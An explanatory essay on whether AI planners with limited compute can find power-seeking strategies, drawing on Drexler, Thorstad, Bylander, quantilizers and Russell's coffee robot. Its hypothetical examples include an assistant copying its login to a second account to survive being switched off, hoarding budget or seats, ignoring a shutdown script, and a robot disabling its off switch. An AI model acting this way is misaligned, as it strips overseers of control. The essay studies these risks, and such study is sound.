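# The search cost of finding power-seeking strategies with limited planning compute

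## Why might a planner with little compute miss power-seeking strategies?

A planner is a system that compares possible plans by their predicted results and picks one. Examples include chess programs, route finders and many AI agents that book, buy or write code for users. Comparing plans takes computation, so a planner can choose only among the plans it has had enough computation to consider. Planning compute is the computation it can use to decide what to do in one task, not the computation developers used earlier to train it.

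A power-seeking strategy gains resources or options, or resists oversight or shutdown, beyond what the task needs. Arguments that AI systems might adopt such strategies usually start from how useful the strategies would be. But a planner with little compute might never find such a strategy, even if it would be useful.

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to book an employee's trip from Chicago to a three-day conference in Lisbon. The trip must cost less than $1,500, and the assistant can draw up and compare at most 200 candidate plans before it commits to one. Most candidates will be ordinary combinations of flights and hotels, but power-seeking strategies are also possible. The assistant could ask the finance department for a higher spending limit and keep that limit for later trips, hold refundable seats on every flight that week, or copy its login details to a second account so that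 it could keep working if the travel desk switched it off. The extra money or seats might even lead to a better trip. But if none of these strategies is among the candidates, the assistant will not carry one out, however well it would have worked.

Power-seeking strategies would often work if instrumental convergence holds. This is the thesis that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates it with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a machine that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running. How much behavior the thesis predicts is disputed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,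 Tarsney (2025) formalizes the thesis and finds some truth in it, but doubts that it predicts much unless we know the agent's final goals, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

### The argument from search cost

The discovery cost of a strategy is the computation a planner can expect to use before it first considers that strategy. In the simplest case, the planner draws candidates independently at random. If each candidate takes *c* units of compute and has a base probability *p* of being a power-seeking strategy, the discovery cost is *c*/*p*. With *p* at one in 10,000, the travel assistant would go through 10,000 candidates on average to find such a strategy. It has about a 2 percent chance of finding one within its 200 candidates.

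The argument that a small budget protects against power-seeking has three premises and a conclusion, each of which raises a question of its own.

1. Power-seeking strategies are long and complex. Does it really take many coordinated steps to gain resources or escape oversight, or can one short action do it?
2. The cost of search rises steeply with the length of a strategy. How steeply, and how far do learned heuristics (rules or estimates from training that say which options to try first) flatten the rise?
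3. The planner's budget is small. When would more search be worth its price, and how far do stronger models and repeated runs stretch the same budget?
4. So the planner is unlikely to find a power-seeking strategy. Do experiments on AI models bear this out, or do models that deliberate longer seek power more often?

The argument shows only that a planner with little compute will probably miss power-seeking strategies, and it covers only strategies the planner has to find for itself. If a user types a power-seeking plan into the request, the planner needs almost no search to find it. A planner with too little compute to find any thirty-step strategy will also miss the harmless, useful ones of that length. The argument therefore helps a developer who needs the system to do real work only if power-seeking strategies are harder to find than the plans needed for that work.

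### Drexler's bounded services

The idea of AI as a system that works with limited time and resources comes in large part from K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in London in 2018, Drexler objected to imagining advanced AI as one rational agent with its own plans for the world. He proposed looking at what AI systems do, which is to perform services "in bounded time with bounded resources". His model example was machine translation, where the system turns one string of characters into another and the job ends with the text, however much the system knows about history or chemistry. His account also allowed for agents. Self-driving cars and systems for military strategy would have to plan and decide, but he expected them to pursue bounded tasks and leave the large choices to human commanders.

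In the technical report that followed, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies the idea to instrumental convergence. He accepts the thesis for goals "of indefinite scope and duration" and notes that Bostrom had tied it to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and more intelligence would not give it one. Drexler writes that pursuing longer-term instrumental subgoals in tasks of bounded scope and duration "would offer no net benefit" and would waste resources.

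A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns only chess, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort. Drexler's favorable case is a task with limits in space, time and scope, under a scoring rule that penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people. The travel assistant's job fits if its score depends on this trip, its price and the work it took, but not if the assistant is told to keep the company's travel costs as low as possible from now on.

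Drexler also argues that if developers put a substantial weight on computing costs, strong optimization will leave a system with little capacity for modeling and planning outside its task. That leaves less room for "perverse plans", which reach a goal by unexpected mechanisms with surprising side effects, "because the planning itself may incur substantial costs" or may need resources that the developers left out to save money. Developers can deliberately set this weight above the market price of computation.

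Drexler makes the two claims together, but they describe different protections. His claim about subgoals concerns what a bounded task rewards. If an assistant thought of copying its login details, it would see that the copy adds nothing to the score for this trip, and more planning compute would not change that. His claim about perverse plans concerns what a bounded planner can find, and it applies even when gaining power would raise the score. If the company scored the assistant on its total savings over five years, a higher spending limit and a second account would both be worth having. Only the difficulty of finding these strategies would then stand in the way, and more planning compute would remove that obstacle. The search-cost argument depends on the second claim, which Drexler supports mostly by analogy: a race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation system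 will never plan a vehicle's path.

Drexler writes that a system might perform tasks unknown to its developers, but that these will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This also does not rule out power-seeking strategies that take little compute to find, or ones that take a lot but help with the objective, as a higher spending limit might help to secure a better flight. Drexler himself describes a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), with full access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could raise the value of a bet on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

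Drexler maintains this position in his more recent essays and states its conditions. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* repeats that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", because optimizing an assignment with a deadline and a budget means using fewer resources. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he calls arguments from instrumental convergence "correct given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. He thinks current systems show "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role.

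According to the same essay, language models learn from text about people who pursue power and want to go on living, and can reproduce those patterns when the context activates them. Drexler regards these patterns as easier to modify than an animal's built-in drives, which may be right. But a planner built on such a model may need almost no search to find a power-seeking strategy that the model has already learned from its training text.

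### From "power would help" to "the agent will pursue power"

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom combines in his statement of instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain values, usually thought to include power, would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many kinds of situation. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values. Bostrom connects the first claim to the second with the word "implying", and many later writers argue for Goal Realization and assume that Goal Pursuit follows.

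Thorstad doubts the step because agents have more than one value. He says money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even Goal Pursuit is weaker than what arguments for AI catastrophe require. He calls the stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. His argument does not involve the compute needed to find power-seeking strategies.

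However, the difficulty of finding power-seeking strategies opens a second gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The chance that a planner pursues power is the chance that it considers a power-seeking strategy, multiplied by the chance that it then picks one. Thorstad's competing values lower the chance of picking, while the difficulty of finding such strategies lowers the chance of considering them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats consideration as a separate condition, requiring that an AI's search include plans for takeover. If the travel assistant has a 2 percent chance of considering a power-seeking strategy and would then choose it half the time, it will pursue power in about one booking in a hundred, so Goal Pursuit would nearly always be false of it even if Goal Realization were entirely true.

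This gap is easy to miss because it disappears for an ideal agent, which considers every option. For example, the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) concern optimal policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and by definition no policy is better than an optimal one, so there is no better option left to find. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on existential risk that follows a similar distinction by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, allows for less ideal agents. It holds that the strength of the thesis depends on the agents' likely goals and on where they fall on a spectrum of rationality. A planner that overlooks good options because it lacks compute falls some way down that spectrum.

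### Horizon, search depth and total budget

A small planning budget is easy to confuse with two other limits that can also keep a planner from seeking power, but for different reasons.

An agent's horizon is how far into the future it cares about results. Formal models often express it with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, as in the model of power-seeking that Thorstad examines. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its value, so at γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one percent. An assistant whose score depends only on the Lisbon trip has a short horizon. A spending limit whose benefits come next year is worth nothing to it, so it would have no use for the strategy even if it discovered it in the first second of planning.

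Search depth is how many steps ahead a planner examines before it judges a position. With a depth of three, the assistant might consider asking for a higher spending limit, waiting for the reply and booking a flight, but its search would not reach a benefit that arrives at step ten. This can happen even to a planner with a long horizon. A chess program, for example, plays for the result of the whole game but usually searches only part of the way to the end. A planner that stops early must still judge the position where it stopped, often with a value estimate, which is a learned guess of how well things will go from there. If the estimate rates a large spending limit highly, a shallow search will favor asking for one without reaching the purchases that make the limit useful.

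The total budget limits how much the planner can examine at any depth. A planner that can evaluate about 1,000 end positions can consider ten options at each of three steps (10³ = 1,000) or two options at each of ten steps (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The number of options per step is called the branching factor. The narrow, deep search covers more steps, but it can miss a power-seeking action that is available immediately if that action isn't one of the two options it considers first. The assistant's cap of 200 candidates works the same way. It may exclude a one-line request to the finance department that a limit on depth alone would not exclude.

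Extra compute lets the assistant search deeper or wider but doesn't change its horizon. If the company starts scoring it on five years of savings, its horizon lengthens without any additional compute.

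## How fast does the cost of search grow with the length of a plan?

A planner without learned guidance has no basis for ranking its options, so the compute it needs depends on how many plans there are. If it has *b* options at each step, there are *b*^*d* plans of *d* steps. With ten options per step, a million evaluations cover every six-step plan. There are 10¹² twelve-step plans, so going from six steps to twelve multiplies the number of evaluations by a million.

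By the same rule, a search can look log(budget) / log(*b*) steps ahead. With ten options per step, doubling the budget adds log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3 of a step, and each extra step takes ten times the budget. The travel assistant's 200 candidates would cover 2.3 steps. The same budget covers fewer steps when each step has more options. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, so a million evaluations cover just under four moves, counting both sides. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, they cover two and a half.

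Finding one plan that works takes fewer evaluations than checking every plan if many plans work. Suppose 1,000 of the 10¹² twelve-step plans end with the assistant holding a second login account. A planner that checks plans in random order will find one after about a billion evaluations on average. If a four-step plan also works, a planner that tries shorter plans first will find it within 11,110 evaluations. So the search-cost argument holds only if even the shortest version of a power-seeking strategy is long.

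Searching from both ends can reduce the number of evaluations far more. The planner searches six steps forward from the present and six steps back from the goal until the two searches meet. With ten options per step in each direction, that takes about two million evaluations instead of 10¹². This works only if the planner already knows exactly which end state it wants to reach. An assistant with the job of saving money over five years has no such end state, but one that has come to treat administrator rights as a target would find a route to them with far fewer evaluations.

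### How hard planning is in the worst case

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives reason to doubt that any method, even one cleverer than checking every plan, can avoid exponential computation on every problem. STRIPS is an early formal language for planning. A STRIPS problem consists of conditions that are true or false, actions that require some conditions and change others, a starting state and a goal. For example, "the assistant has a booking code" might be a condition, and the action of paying for a seat might require it. With *n* conditions there are 2^*n* possible states, so 20 conditions give about a million. The shortest working plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2^*n* steps, but it can still be exponentially long.

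Bylander proves that deciding whether a working plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. The proof translates any computation with this memory limit into a planning problem whose actions imitate the computation's steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Most computer scientists expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solutions, but, as Bylander notes, nobody has proved it.

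Planning is easy when actions require only that certain conditions are true and never make a condition false. A planner can then apply every available action, see what has become possible and repeat until nothing changes, which takes at most *n* rounds for *n* conditions. Collecting permissions can work like this if each new access right may open up others and closes off none. If a supervisor revokes one right whenever the assistant gains another, the problem may no longer be easy.

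Real planners also face chance, since the same action can have different results. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, consider a planner with a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. Their algorithm tries each of *k* actions *C* times, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth *H*. It then works back up this tree, averaging over the random results and taking the best action at each level. The running time is on the order of (*kC*)^*H*. It doesn't depend on the number of states, so the algorithm can plan in an infinitely large world, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

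The required search depth depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose the agent can ignore rewards that discounting has cut below 1 percent of their value. At a discount factor of γ = 0.5, that happens after seven steps, and at γ = 0.9, after 44. Kearns and colleagues prove that any planner that learns about the world only through a simulator needs on the order of 2^*H* calls in the worst case, where *H* is the number of steps. That is 128 calls for seven steps and about 18 trillion for 44. Their proof relies on no unproven conjecture and uses a tree with two actions at each step and a reward at one randomly chosen endpoint. Trying a wrong endpoint rules out only that endpoint.

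In many worlds, different sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the planner can merge them. With 5,000 reachable states, a twelve-level tree then needs at most 60,000 entries, 5,000 per level. The lower bound also doesn't cover a planner that can read a description of how the world works. For example, an assistant that finds a company policy promising automatic approval for any increase under $500 doesn't have to discover this by trial and error.

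Worst-case results apply to the hardest problems in a class, and typical problems may be easier. Bylander suggests studying average running time instead, and cites his own finding that efficient methods solve most planning problems under certain assumptions about how the problems arise. A hard class can also contain easy goals. With ten options per step, a planner can find any three-step plan within 1,110 evaluations, even if other goals in the same world require exponentially long plans. A developer who wants to rely on limited compute to keep a system from finding power-seeking strategies would need a lower bound on the compute required to find them in the environment where the system will work, and neither Bylander nor Kearns and colleagues offer one.

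### Drawing whole plans

Many planners built on language models draw complete plans from the model, score them and carry out the best one, instead of working through a tree. If each draw has a base probability *p* of being a power-seeking strategy, finding one takes 1/*p* draws on average, and the chance of finding at least one in *N* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in 10,000, this chance reaches one half after about 6,900 draws and 95 percent after about 30,000. While the chance is small, it is almost exactly *N* × *p*, so doubling *N* nearly doubles it.

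The *b*^*d* rule is a special case of the 1/*p* rule. If the planner picks each of twelve steps at random from ten options, each plan has probability *p* = 10⁻¹², so 1/*p* is 10¹², which equals *b*^*d*. A learned policy that favors the right steps can greatly raise *p* without shortening the plan.

A planner that carries out the highest-scoring of *N* draws can choose a power-seeking strategy only if it has drawn at least one. If each draw has a chance *p* of being a power-seeking strategy, the chance of drawing at least one is at most the sum of the chances for each draw, or *N* × *p*. This bound holds for any scoring rule, even one that ranks power-seeking strategies above everything else. If *p* is one in a million, a planner that picks the best of 200 draws has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of choosing a power-seeking strategy on a given task.

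The scores determine how close the chance comes to the bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that the best of *n* draws is a given output *y*, assuming no ties. This probability is *F*(*y*)^*n* − *F*⁻(*y*)^*n*, where *F*(*y*) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. If a kind of plan makes up 1 percent of draws, *n* is 10, and these plans outscore all others, the planner picks one 9.6 percent of the time, close to the bound of 10 percent. If they instead sit in the middle of the ranking, with half of all draws below them, the planner picks one about 0.02 percent of the time, far below their 1 percent share of draws.

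Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far selection moves a model from its original behavior. It averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the selected outputs have become. Beirami and colleagues prove that for the best of *n* draws it is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For 200 draws, this upper bound is 4.3. But if power-seeking strategies are rare and outscore everything else, they could become almost 200 times as likely and still add little to the average, because they would remain rare.

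A related method, soft best-of-*N*, picks among the draws at random but favors high scores. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that with a finite number of draws, this method always stays closer to the model's original behavior than it would with unlimited draws. A small budget therefore limits optimization, although the result again concerns the average over all outputs.

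Drawing more plans also makes the result depend more on the accuracy of the scoring rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that when a learned scorer is accurate only on typical outputs, picking the best of *N* invites reward hacking, where outputs that are not good get high scores. A larger sample contains more unusual plans, and some will score well by mistake. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty when the scorer is uncertain about an output. This could help against unusual power-seeking strategies, but probably not against ones that look ordinary.

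The *N* × *p* bound holds only if every draw has the same base probability, *p*. If the planner uses its best early drafts to write new ones, *p* can rise during the search. The bound also covers only a single task, and the probability adds up over many parallel runs.

### Quantilizers

A small compute budget stops limiting selection once someone enlarges it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which limits selection however much compute the system has. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of these at random according to the base probabilities. If *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that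 picks the best action in the distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma that a quantilizer picks any action with at most 1/*q* times its base probability. The actions in the top fraction have a combined base probability of *q*, so scaling that total up to 1 multiplies each action's probability by 1/*q*. Actions outside the top fraction drop to zero. The same factor limits expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has higher expected utility.

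The bound for a quantilizer resembles the best-of-*N* bound, with 1/*q* in place of *N*. The best of 100 draws and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 both raise the chance of a rare plan at most a hundredfold. If the company gives its best-of-100 planner enough compute for 10,000 draws, that limit rises to 10,000. A quantilizer with the same extra compute can rank more plans and estimate the top 1 percent better, but its limit stays at 100.

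MIRI presents the design partly as a defense against power-seeking. If seizing resources is very unusual under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, even if it would score well. The same holds for building another AI that maximizes the score without restraint, which would be a convenient shortcut for a system that only has to reach a high score.

All of this depends on the base distribution. Suppose 2 percent of human travel agents' plans involve holding far more refundable seats than the trip needs, and these plans score best. Then every plan in the top 1 percent could be one of them, and the quantilizer would hold extra seats every time. This is consistent with the bound, because 100 times 2 percent is more than 100 percent. In general, the 1/*q* factor gives no guarantee for any kind of plan whose base probability is *q* or more.

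Taylor also identified repeated choices as a weakness. Suppose the assistant quantilizes each step of a twelve-step plan separately with *q* = 0.1. Each step can become ten times as likely, so the whole plan can become 10¹² times as likely. If each step initially has a probability of one in ten, the plan's probability could rise from 10⁻¹² to 1. If the assistant quantilizes over whole plans instead, the same plan has a probability of at most 10⁻¹¹. A limit on selection therefore preserves the protection that length provides only if it applies to the whole plan.

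Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks and games where the score didn't match what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a player could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the score gamed it in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than those agents by the designer's standard. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's systems learned from samples of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the lemma didn't strictly hold for them. How to train a true quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion published by Forethought.

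### Why length alone does not set the cost

A combination lock gives a reward only for the full correct sequence. Most tasks give some sign along the way that a plan is going well. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measure how much this helps. They start from a simple algorithm that, at each step, tries every sequence of the next *k* actions, follows each with *m* random continuations to the end of the task, and averages the total rewards. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

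For a task of *T* steps with *A* actions at each, the algorithm uses *T*²*A*^*k* × *m* simulated steps, which equals *T*²*A*^(*k* + log_*A* *m*). The effective horizon *H* measures how far the algorithm has to search. It is the smallest value of *k* + log_*A* *m* at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The search therefore needs *T*²*A*^*H* simulated steps, with *H* in the exponent instead of the plan length *T*. In the worst case, a task needs about *T* × *A*^*T* / 2 steps.

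If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, *H* is about as large as *T*, and the search takes as much compute as the *b*^*d* rule suggests. If every right action earns a reward immediately, *H* barely grows with the length of the task. *H* stays just as low if all those rewards arrive together at the end, because the random continuations run to the end and collect them. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that *H* is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions. In the worst case, the search would take about 10²⁵ simulated steps, but two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, solve the task in fewer than 1.5 million.

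Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with the performance of these algorithms on 155 tasks from video games and grid puzzles. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the best average result if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. Among the tasks PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual number, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. Predictions from the effective horizon were typically off by a factor of 31, and those from the worst-case formula by a factor of 72 billion.

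The study covers worlds with no randomness and a fixed list of actions, and it measures how much trial and error it takes to learn a task. But its algorithm is adapted from a planning method, so the same reasoning applies to a planner that tries actions in a simulator. Calculating *H* requires a full table of the task's states, which nobody has for an office with its software and people. The measure also leaves out generalization, which is using what worked in one situation in similar ones.

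Power-seeking strategies can have a short effective horizon because power is useful in many ways. Suppose booking the Lisbon trip takes twelve steps with ten options each, and one option at the first step is to ask the finance department for a higher spending limit. After that request, 30 percent of random continuations end in an acceptable booking, compared with 10 percent after any other first step. The assistant can use its 200 candidates to try 20 random continuations of each first option. The request will then lead to more acceptable bookings than any other option about seven times in ten, even though the assistant has examined almost none of the 10¹² complete plans.

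By contrast, copying the assistant's login details to a second account helps only if the travel desk later switches the assistant off and a particular series of further steps restarts the booking. Random continuations would almost never show a benefit, so finding out that the copy is useful could take nearly as much search as opening a combination lock.

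## Are power-seeking strategies long and complex?

"Long and complex" can refer to at least four properties of a strategy, and they often come apart.

The *d* in the *b*^*d* rule is the number of actions in the strategy, each of which a planner without learned guidance has to choose correctly.

A strategy's description length is the length of the shortest text or program that specifies it. This length matters for planners that write their plans in words or code. If each extra bit halves the chance that such a planner writes a plan, a plan whose shortest description is *L* bits has a base probability of about 2^−*L*. "Hold a refundable seat on every flight this week" might take 300 actions to carry out but only nine words to describe. A random 20-digit access code takes one action to enter but about 66 bits to describe, because it has no description shorter than the code itself.

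The delay is the number of steps before a strategy's benefit appears. The discovery cost covers only the search up to the point when the planner first considers the strategy, so it doesn't include the delay. But a planner that can't see the benefit will probably discard the strategy, and it has no early signs to guide its search.

A long plan can be as easy to find as a short one if many variants of it would work. Suppose a twelve-step plan succeeds whenever four particular steps are right, whatever happens in the other eight. With ten options per step, 10⁸ of the 10¹² possible plans succeed, so a random search finds one after about 10,000 draws, the same number it would need to find the only working plan of four steps.

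### Three cases

Power-seeking strategies range from ignoring one message to taking over a country, and the four measures give very different results for them.

| | Leaving a shutdown command unexecuted | Keeping more access or budget than a task needs | Gaining lasting control against human resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | None beyond continuing the task | One request, or none if nobody takes the access back | Probably thousands |
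| Shortest description | A few words | One sentence | Short as a goal, long as usable instructions |
| Delay before the benefit | One step | A few steps if it helps with this task, many if it only helps with later ones | Perhaps years, though money and access may come sooner |
| Variants that would work | Almost any other action | Many | Perhaps many, but probably a tiny share of plans that long |

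Suppose the travel desk tells the assistant to run a shutdown script before it books the hotel. If running the script is one of ten options, a planner that chose at random would ignore the command 90 percent of the time. A trained assistant would probably obey far more often because of its training, even though disobeying is just as easy to find. Ignoring the command works as a strategy only because the shutdown needs the assistant's cooperation. If the travel desk can stop the program from the server, ignoring the command won't prevent the shutdown, and the assistant would need to have a copy running elsewhere. Developers can therefore make strategies for resisting shutdown longer by putting the shutdown mechanism outside the assistant's control.

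A request for extra access can come at any point in a plan, so longer plans have more chances to include one. If one in 100 options at each step is a request for more access than the trip needs, a random 12-step plan has an 11 percent chance of including at least one such request, and a 24-step plan has a 21 percent chance. Keeping the access may take no action. If the finance department raises the limit for one trip and forgets to lower it, the assistant keeps the higher limit.

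Barak and Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that lasting control might require setting up many companies to raise money, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. If a plan has 30 stages and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 4 percent of the time. Retrying each failed stage once would raise that to 74 percent if the retry is as likely to work as the first try. A retry may be less likely to work against people who resist, because the first failure can alert them.

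The system would also have to be good at many different things. *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against predictions of AI doom, predicts that training will remove the flaws that hurt a system in its own field and leave others in place. For example, the chess champion Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. One reply is that developers may well train systems in strategic planning, influencing people and controlling physical equipment, which are many of the skills a takeover would need.

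A system doesn't have to find a long strategy all at once. With ten options per step, there are 10³⁰ plans of 30 steps. A planner that looks three steps ahead, carries out the best sequence and then plans again examines only 1,000 sequences each time, or 10,000 over ten rounds. This works if three steps are enough to show whether it is making progress. Money and access rights are easy to count, so a planner that values them could see its progress early. It would be much harder to tell after three steps whether a secret laboratory will be useful.

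### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's coffee example is the best-known case of a short power-seeking strategy. In workshop slides, Russell (2017) states that a robot sent to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off switch. In Scientific American, he writes that this drive to keep existing follows from having any purpose the machine can't achieve once it is off, and is neither innate nor built in by people. He adds that the robot might exterminate anyone who could interfere. The same logic gives a reason for both actions, but disabling a switch within reach takes one step, while exterminating everyone who might interfere would take much longer and be closer to a campaign for lasting control.

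Russell gave a more formal version in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. He used a Markov decision process, a model defined by the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the optimal agent will press the button, however small the chance that the human would have intervened.

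Let ε be the chance that the human switches the agent off before it gets the coffee. The agent succeeds with probability 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone, and with certainty if it presses the button. If pressing causes no delay, it is the better choice for any ε above zero. But if pressing delays the coffee by one step and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, pressing is better only when ε is greater than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, pressing is better only if the human is more than 1 percent likely to switch the agent off.

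Finding the strategy is easy in Russell's model. With ten options per step, a planner will reach "press the button, then fetch the coffee" within 110 evaluations. However, the model already contains everything the planner needs to know:

- the button is an available action;
- pressing it stops the human;
- the human might otherwise switch the agent off;
- an agent that is off fetches no coffee.

A real robot may lack some of this knowledge. *No coffee if dead* explicitly requires the agent to have enough "big-picture awareness" to connect being off with the coffee not arriving. If a robot's model of the world includes the floor plan, the doors and the coffee machine but not the off switch, no amount of planning compute will lead it to disable the switch. This safeguard lasts only until someone adds the missing facts. A planner built on a language model has probably learned them already, because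 people have written so much about machines and off switches.

Even a planner with the right facts may not see why pressing the button that disables its off switch is useful. If its model specifies that the chance of a shutdown on each trip, ε, is one in 1,000, it can compare the two plans with a short calculation. If it has to learn this by simulating trips to the coffee machine, a set of 200 trips has only an 18 percent chance of including a shutdown. Otherwise, pressing the button will look like a wasted step. So a planner can consider pressing the button almost immediately and still need thousands of simulations to find a reason to do it.

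Russell also describes a robot that would leave the switch alone. It aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behavior as evidence about them. Its optimal solution includes asking permission and letting people switch it off. This robot could find the button as easily as any other robot, but would have a reason not to press it.

### Are most successful plans dangerous?

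A robot can usually do an easy task like fetching coffee without seizing anything, but some writers argue that power-seeking plans are the normal way to succeed at very hard tasks. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, discusses a hypothetical list of every plan that would cure cancer. It argues that most of these plans would acquire resources in ways that conflict with human values, because the general pursuit of goals takes few bits to specify, while human values take many.

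In reply, a commenter replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task but clearly fails for chess, so it needs an account of how hard a task has to be for the argument to work. The commenter guessed that it would also fail for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

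Rob Bensinger makes the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that could be written down, weighted by length, and learning only that it would achieve something far beyond human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software). He expects carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because such a hard task requires capabilities that could do many other dangerous things, and the plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People are potential threats, and their bodies and the things they depend on are useful resources.

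Bensinger's claim is about the plans that succeed, but a planner also has to search through the ones that fail. Suppose one plan in 10¹² succeeds and 99 percent of the successful ones are dangerous. A random search would then need about 10¹² draws to find a dangerous plan that works, and about 10¹⁴ to find a safe one. A planner limited to a million draws would almost certainly find neither, while one with enough compute to do the task would usually find a dangerous plan first. If Bensinger is right, a small budget protects people only by making the planner useless for that task. A somewhat larger budget could be the worst of all, because it would be enough to find a dangerous plan but not a safe one.

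Weighting plans by length may not favor dangerous ones. One reader of Bensinger's essay pointed out that a complete plan for taking over the world may be more complex than a modest plan that also succeeds. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, a type of plan that needs 20 more bits must have about a million working variants to match the weight of one shorter plan. Takeover plans might have that many, since a plan with plenty of spare resources can go wrong in many places and still succeed. Bensinger doesn't estimate how many extra bits these plans need or how many variants would work.

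Alex Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, objected to the whole approach in January 2026 on his website, TurnTrout. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favor similar actions, whereas Bensinger claims that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence". He argues that "most plans" is meaningless until someone chooses a probability distribution over plans, and that this choice is an assumption about how the AI system generates and selects them. A system averse to lying would settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if both faced the same task in the same world.

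Turner accepts that the world limits what a planner can do and determines how much its chance of success falls if it considers only safe plans. He calls this loss the alignment tax. Whether a system accepts the loss depends on how it was built. For example, a system with an imperfect safety filter might reject dangerous plans and keep searching until it found a safe one that works. With the numbers above, this would take about 100 times as much search, so a tight compute budget could make it harder for the system to stick to safe plans.

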